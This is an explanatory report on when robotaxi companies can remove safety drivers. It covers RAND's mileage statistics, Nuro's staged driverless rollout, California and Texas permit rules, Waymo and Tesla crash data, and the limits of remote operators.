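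In Britain, BSI's *PAS 1884* (2021) gives guidance on selecting and training safety operators, and on testing and refreshing their skills. Trials do not always follow such guidance fully. Flower and colleagues thought the bus trial's training appeared to follow the American consortium's advice, but the consortium recommends a formal test and the operators took none.

California's regulations are the only binding ones in the table. Until the 2026 revision, they required test drivers to have held a licence for at least three years and to have a reasonably clean record. Companies had to train them in defensive driving, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations. For a few years the state also collected drivers' reaction times after alerts. Few, if any, of the other rules came closer to requiring measured performance on the road.

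Waymo's framework comes closest to treating attention as something that changes during a shift. Its twenty countermeasures fall under five headings: continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time vigilance assessment, supplemental engagement (extra tasks to keep people engaged) and adaptive scheduling. But Waymo designed the framework for its own operations, and no other company has to follow it.

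None of these documents appears to require a company to show what share of unannounced failures its drivers catch. A regulator could require that figure, along with the results of random video checks, as a condition of testing on public roads. The figures would be imperfect, and companies would have an incentive to plant easy faults, so the regulator or an independent examiner should choose the faults. A company without these figures could collect them while testing on a closed course.

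## When can the safety driver leave the car?

A company can remove the safety driver once the car drives well enough alone, but test miles with a driver aboard don't directly show whether it does, because they reflect the performance of the driver and the software together. If a supervised fleet drives a million miles without a crash, the software may be excellent, or the drivers may have prevented every crash it would have caused.

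Waymo's simulations suggested that its test cars would have had more than twice as many collisions and bumps in 2019 without safety drivers.

Supervised driving also hides problems other than crashes. When a test car gets stuck at roadworks, the safety driver takes the wheel and drives on. Without a driver, the car blocks the lane until it frees itself or somebody helps.

### How many miles would be enough?

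Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If deaths happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which at the human death rate takes about 275 million miles. A fleet that drives this far without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

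Even a good fleet could easily fail this test. If its cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, it would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. For an 80% chance, its cars would have to be about 13 times safer than human drivers. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Even 275 million miles with safety drivers aboard would leave a lot of doubt about how safe the system is without them. Suppose the drivers prevent nine in ten of the deaths that the system would otherwise cause. A supervised record of 275 million miles without a death would then show only that the system alone is no more than ten times as deadly as human drivers. Nobody knows the real share, because the failures that would cause such deaths are so rare.

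### Evidence that accumulates faster

Companies can look at less severe crashes, which happen more often. Kalra and Paddock also used rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the same calculation, a fleet would need 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

A low rate of minor crashes is encouraging, but minor and fatal crashes can have different causes. An overly cautious car may often be hit from behind without anyone being badly hurt. Another may rarely scrape a kerb but fail to detect a pedestrian in the dark once in a few million miles.

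Engineers can send a dummy into the car's path a hundred times on a closed course, and vary its speed and clothing thousands of times in simulation. These tests show how the car handles the chosen situations, but they don't give a crash rate for real roads. Waymo estimated that rate more directly, by simulating what would have happened on supervised drives if the safety driver hadn't taken over.

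All of these methods leave some doubt, so the first driverless miles are always partly an experiment. A company can still control how much harm the experiment could do.

### How Nuro removed its drivers

Nuro, a company that develops automated driving systems, is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. The service will use Lucid's Gravity, an electric SUV with an ordinary driver's seat. The companies removed the safety driver in stages:

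| Date | Stage | Who was in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Tests on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston | Safety driver |
| April 2026 | Test rides for Uber employees | Safety driver |
| May 2026 | California permits for driverless testing, and for carrying passengers with a safety driver | Safety driver |
| November 2026 | Driverless tests on public roads | Nobody |
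| Early 2027 (planned) | Public service | Nobody |

Sources differ on two of these dates. Supervised tests began in December according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area* (Faisal, 2026), but in January according to *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* (Kothari). Nuro received the driverless permit in May according to Faisal, but in April according to *California approves Nuro for autonomous robotaxi pilot testing* (Awan, 2026). The employee rides began by April 13, when Nuro announced them in *A Milestone Toward Robotaxi Deployment* (2026).

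Nuro ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas before using public roads without a driver. According to Faisal, these covered encounters with pedestrians and road users who failed to give way, and Nuro also ran large-scale simulations. The companies announced on November 24 that driverless tests had begun. Uber's employees will ride before the public does. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) gives a public launch target of the first quarter of 2027, while Electrek had earlier reported late 2026.

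The driverless tests started in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, with a fleet of more than 100 cars. Kothari reports that these cars have upgraded hardware and software compared with those in the previous phase. The upgrades presumably improve the cars, but they make the supervised miles weaker evidence about the driverless cars, because a somewhat different car drove those miles. Engineers can replay old recordings through new software, but if the sensors have changed, the recordings won't match what the new car would have detected.

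The driverless tests won't produce much statistical evidence before the launch either. If 100 cars each drove 100 miles a day until the end of March, they would cover about 1.3 million miles, less than the 1.6 million needed to assess even the rate of reported crashes. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, there would still be an 87% chance of no deaths over that distance.

These tests are more useful for finding practical problems, such as cars that get stuck, and for limiting the harm if Nuro is wrong. A small fleet that is much more dangerous than expected will probably kill fewer people than a large one before anyone notices the danger. Nuro can also put safety drivers back in the Gravity for a new city or a major software update. Tesla can't do this with its production Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

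### What regulators require first

In California, a company needs one permit to test with a safety driver and another to test without one. The DMV listed 26 companies with permits to test with a driver in October 2026, but only six with driverless permits in November. It limits each driverless permit to particular places and conditions. Nuro may test the Gravity without a driver in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at any hour, at up to 45 mph, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. WeRide, another robotaxi developer, may test without a driver only in San Jose and Santa Clara, and only in daytime.

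Law Street Media's *Nuro Allowed To Test Driverless Vehicles In California* describes what the state required in 2020, when Nuro got permission to test without a driver. Among other things, a company had to:

- verify that its vehicles could operate without a driver, were at Level 4 or 5, and met federal safety standards or had an exemption
- confirm that it had tested them under controlled conditions that simulated the planned area
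- notify local governments
- write a plan telling police and other emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles
- monitor the vehicles' status continuously
- train its remote operators.

California's 2020 requirements make sense, but they don't include a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of supervised miles. A company could meet all of them without estimating how often its cars would crash with no safety driver. California revised its rules in April 2026, so some details may have changed.

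Texas requires less. Under Senate Bill 2807, a company that wants to run a commercial driverless service must state that its cars can obey traffic laws, record their driving and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It doesn't need a permit for supervised testing first. The state relies more on acting after something has gone wrong, and it can suspend a service that endangers the public.

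Tesla runs robotaxis without safety monitors in Texas, but in California its permit only allows testing with a safety driver. When Nuro obtained its driverless permit, Tesla hadn't applied for one, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*.

Both states could ask for better evidence. A company could estimate the crash rate of its planned hardware and software without safety drivers, and state how uncertain the estimate is. It could also say in advance which results would make it put the drivers back. This commitment is particularly useful because a company that has announced a launch date will find it hard to judge bad news impartially.

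### How driverless fleets have performed

Driverless miles show directly how the system performs without a safety driver, and Waymo has published the most evidence. Its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%).

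This is strong evidence that Waymo could safely remove its drivers in those cities, although Waymo's own employees produced it. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because at the rate RAND used, crashes involving human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since then, so newer figures can be more precise.

Tesla has much less driverless experience. Its robotaxis drove nearly 2 million miles without a monitor up to September 2026. Motorhead, a critic of the company, counted 24 crashes during those miles in federal data. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least one caused an injury that needed hospital treatment. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had about 1.5 reported injuries over that distance, so these figures can't show whether Tesla's cars injure people more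 often than human drivers do.

Tesla's driverless robotaxis had about one crash per 83,000 miles. Fortune (2026) estimated one crash per 57,000 miles, from 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, for the period when nearly all of Tesla's robotaxis had monitors. With so few crashes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The software and the streets may also have changed, so these figures don't show that removing the monitors made the cars safer.

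The descriptions of individual crashes are more informative. Tesla kept them confidential until May 2026, when it released descriptions of 17 crashes, all with a monitor on board. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces them. In eight, another road user hit the robotaxi, which was usually stationary, and a monitor could have done little to prevent it. In six others, the robotaxi was driving itself when it touched a fixed object or a parked vehicle, such as a metal chain, a trailer hitch or an electrical pole. One of these six happened after a tyre puncture. Of the remaining three crashes, one involved a dog and two involved remote operators.

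The car's errors caused most of those six contacts, and the monitors didn't prevent them. None was serious, but they give some reason to doubt that a monitor would have caught a more dangerous error of the same kind.

### The Cybercab's first crashes

Tesla began its Cybercab service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The same day, federal regulators started examining the data behind Tesla's certification that the car meets US safety standards, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). They are interested in how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some of the standards don't apply to a car without conventional controls.

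By mid-November, the federal data included eight Cybercab crashes. Only four involved driverless cars, all in Austin, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The other four Cybercabs had steering wheels and human supervisors, and crashed in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah.

Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says the driverless Cybercabs were travelling at no more than about 5 mph, and that both injury crashes happened in faster tests with a human driver. But Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and involved a hospital.

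The federal data have other weaknesses. A company has to report a crash if the automated system was in use within the 30 seconds before it and the crash caused an injury or enough damage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that first reports may be incomplete and that one crash can produce several reports. The data also leave out mileage, which matters because four crashes would be a poor record over a few thousand miles but a much better one over a million.

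### Remote advice and remote driving

When the driver leaves, a remote operator takes over part of the job. Some only advise the system, which still steers and brakes, while others drive the car themselves.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise, and that the system can reject their advice. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes one exception. Specially trained staff can move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never done this outside training.

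Tesla's remote operators do drive its cars, and Motorhead found five crashes that happened while they were doing so. In at least four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Electrek describes three:

- In July 2025, an operator in Austin drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury.
- In January 2026, another operator in Austin hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.
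- In May 2026, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

In both Austin crashes, a safety monitor had asked for remote help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says the monitor was behind the wheel each time. If so, the monitor could have braked, but may have assumed that the remote operator could see the obstacle. Two people supervising the same car are not much use if each relies on the other, so a company should make clear who is in charge.

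Loynds points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the takeovers that went well. Tesla doesn't publish the total number of remote takeovers, so the crash rate is unknown. Five crashes in 500 takeovers would be a rate of 1%, while five in 50,000 would be 0.01%.

Motorhead also found no crash during remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, as we'd expect if their staff don't drive the cars. This doesn't rule out harm from remote advice, since bad advice could contribute to a crash while the system is driving. But an adviser's mistake is probably less dangerous than a remote driver's, because the system can brake for an obstacle the adviser missed.

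The reports may also undercount remote driving. Tesla listed the system as engaged in all five crashes. For two of them, it didn't list a remote operator in the driver field, and only the written descriptions showed that a person had been driving.

### Delay and lost connections

A remote driver sees the road slightly late because the car has to compress its camera images and send them over a mobile network. The remote driver's commands then take time to travel back. Suppose these delays total half a second. At 45 mph, a car with an attentive test driver who responds in 1.14 seconds travels 23 metres before braking. With an equally quick remote driver, it travels 33 metres.

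The same delay matters much less at low speeds. At 9 mph it adds 2 metres, which may have contributed to the barricade crash. At 2 mph it adds less than half a metre, so it probably doesn't explain the crash into the tree stump. The operator may have been unable to see the stump through the car's cameras. A person in the driver's seat might have missed it too, but could have got out to look.

A stopped car that is waiting for advice waits longer if the connection fails. If the connection fails while somebody is driving remotely, the system has to take back control or stop, possibly in a situation it has already failed to handle. An immediate stop is usually fine at walking pace but can be dangerous on a motorway. This is a good reason to restrict remote driving to very low speeds unless the system can bring the car to a safe stop without help.

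A company also needs separate evidence that remote driving is safe before the safety driver leaves the car. The trainees in Las Vegas often needed a safety driver to intervene. They were still learning, but a company shouldn't assume that someone who drives well in a car will drive well remotely.

### Can remote staff do the driver's job?

Remote staff can meet the four conditions for a working fallback when a car has stopped safely and sent a request for help. They learn about the problem from the request, and they usually have minutes rather than seconds to study the scene. Their advice is often enough to get the car moving, and if it isn't, the company can send someone to drive it away.

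Whether remote operators can refuse to move a car depends on their employer. An operator with a queue of stuck cars and impatient passengers may feel pressure to get each car moving quickly. The company should let operators refuse when they can't see enough, even if the passengers then have to wait half an hour for someone to arrive. Waiting would have avoided the tree stump in Houston.

Remote staff are a poor substitute for a safety driver in a silent failure at speed. Waymo has far too few of them on duty to watch every car. Assigning one person to each car would help only a little, because that person would have as much trouble staying attentive as a safety driver does, and would also have a narrower view and a delay.

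Remote staff can replace the safety driver in helping a car that signals for help, but they can't reliably catch errors that the car doesn't detect. Before removing the driver, the company needs evidence that these errors are rare enough for the car to operate safely without anyone watching for them.
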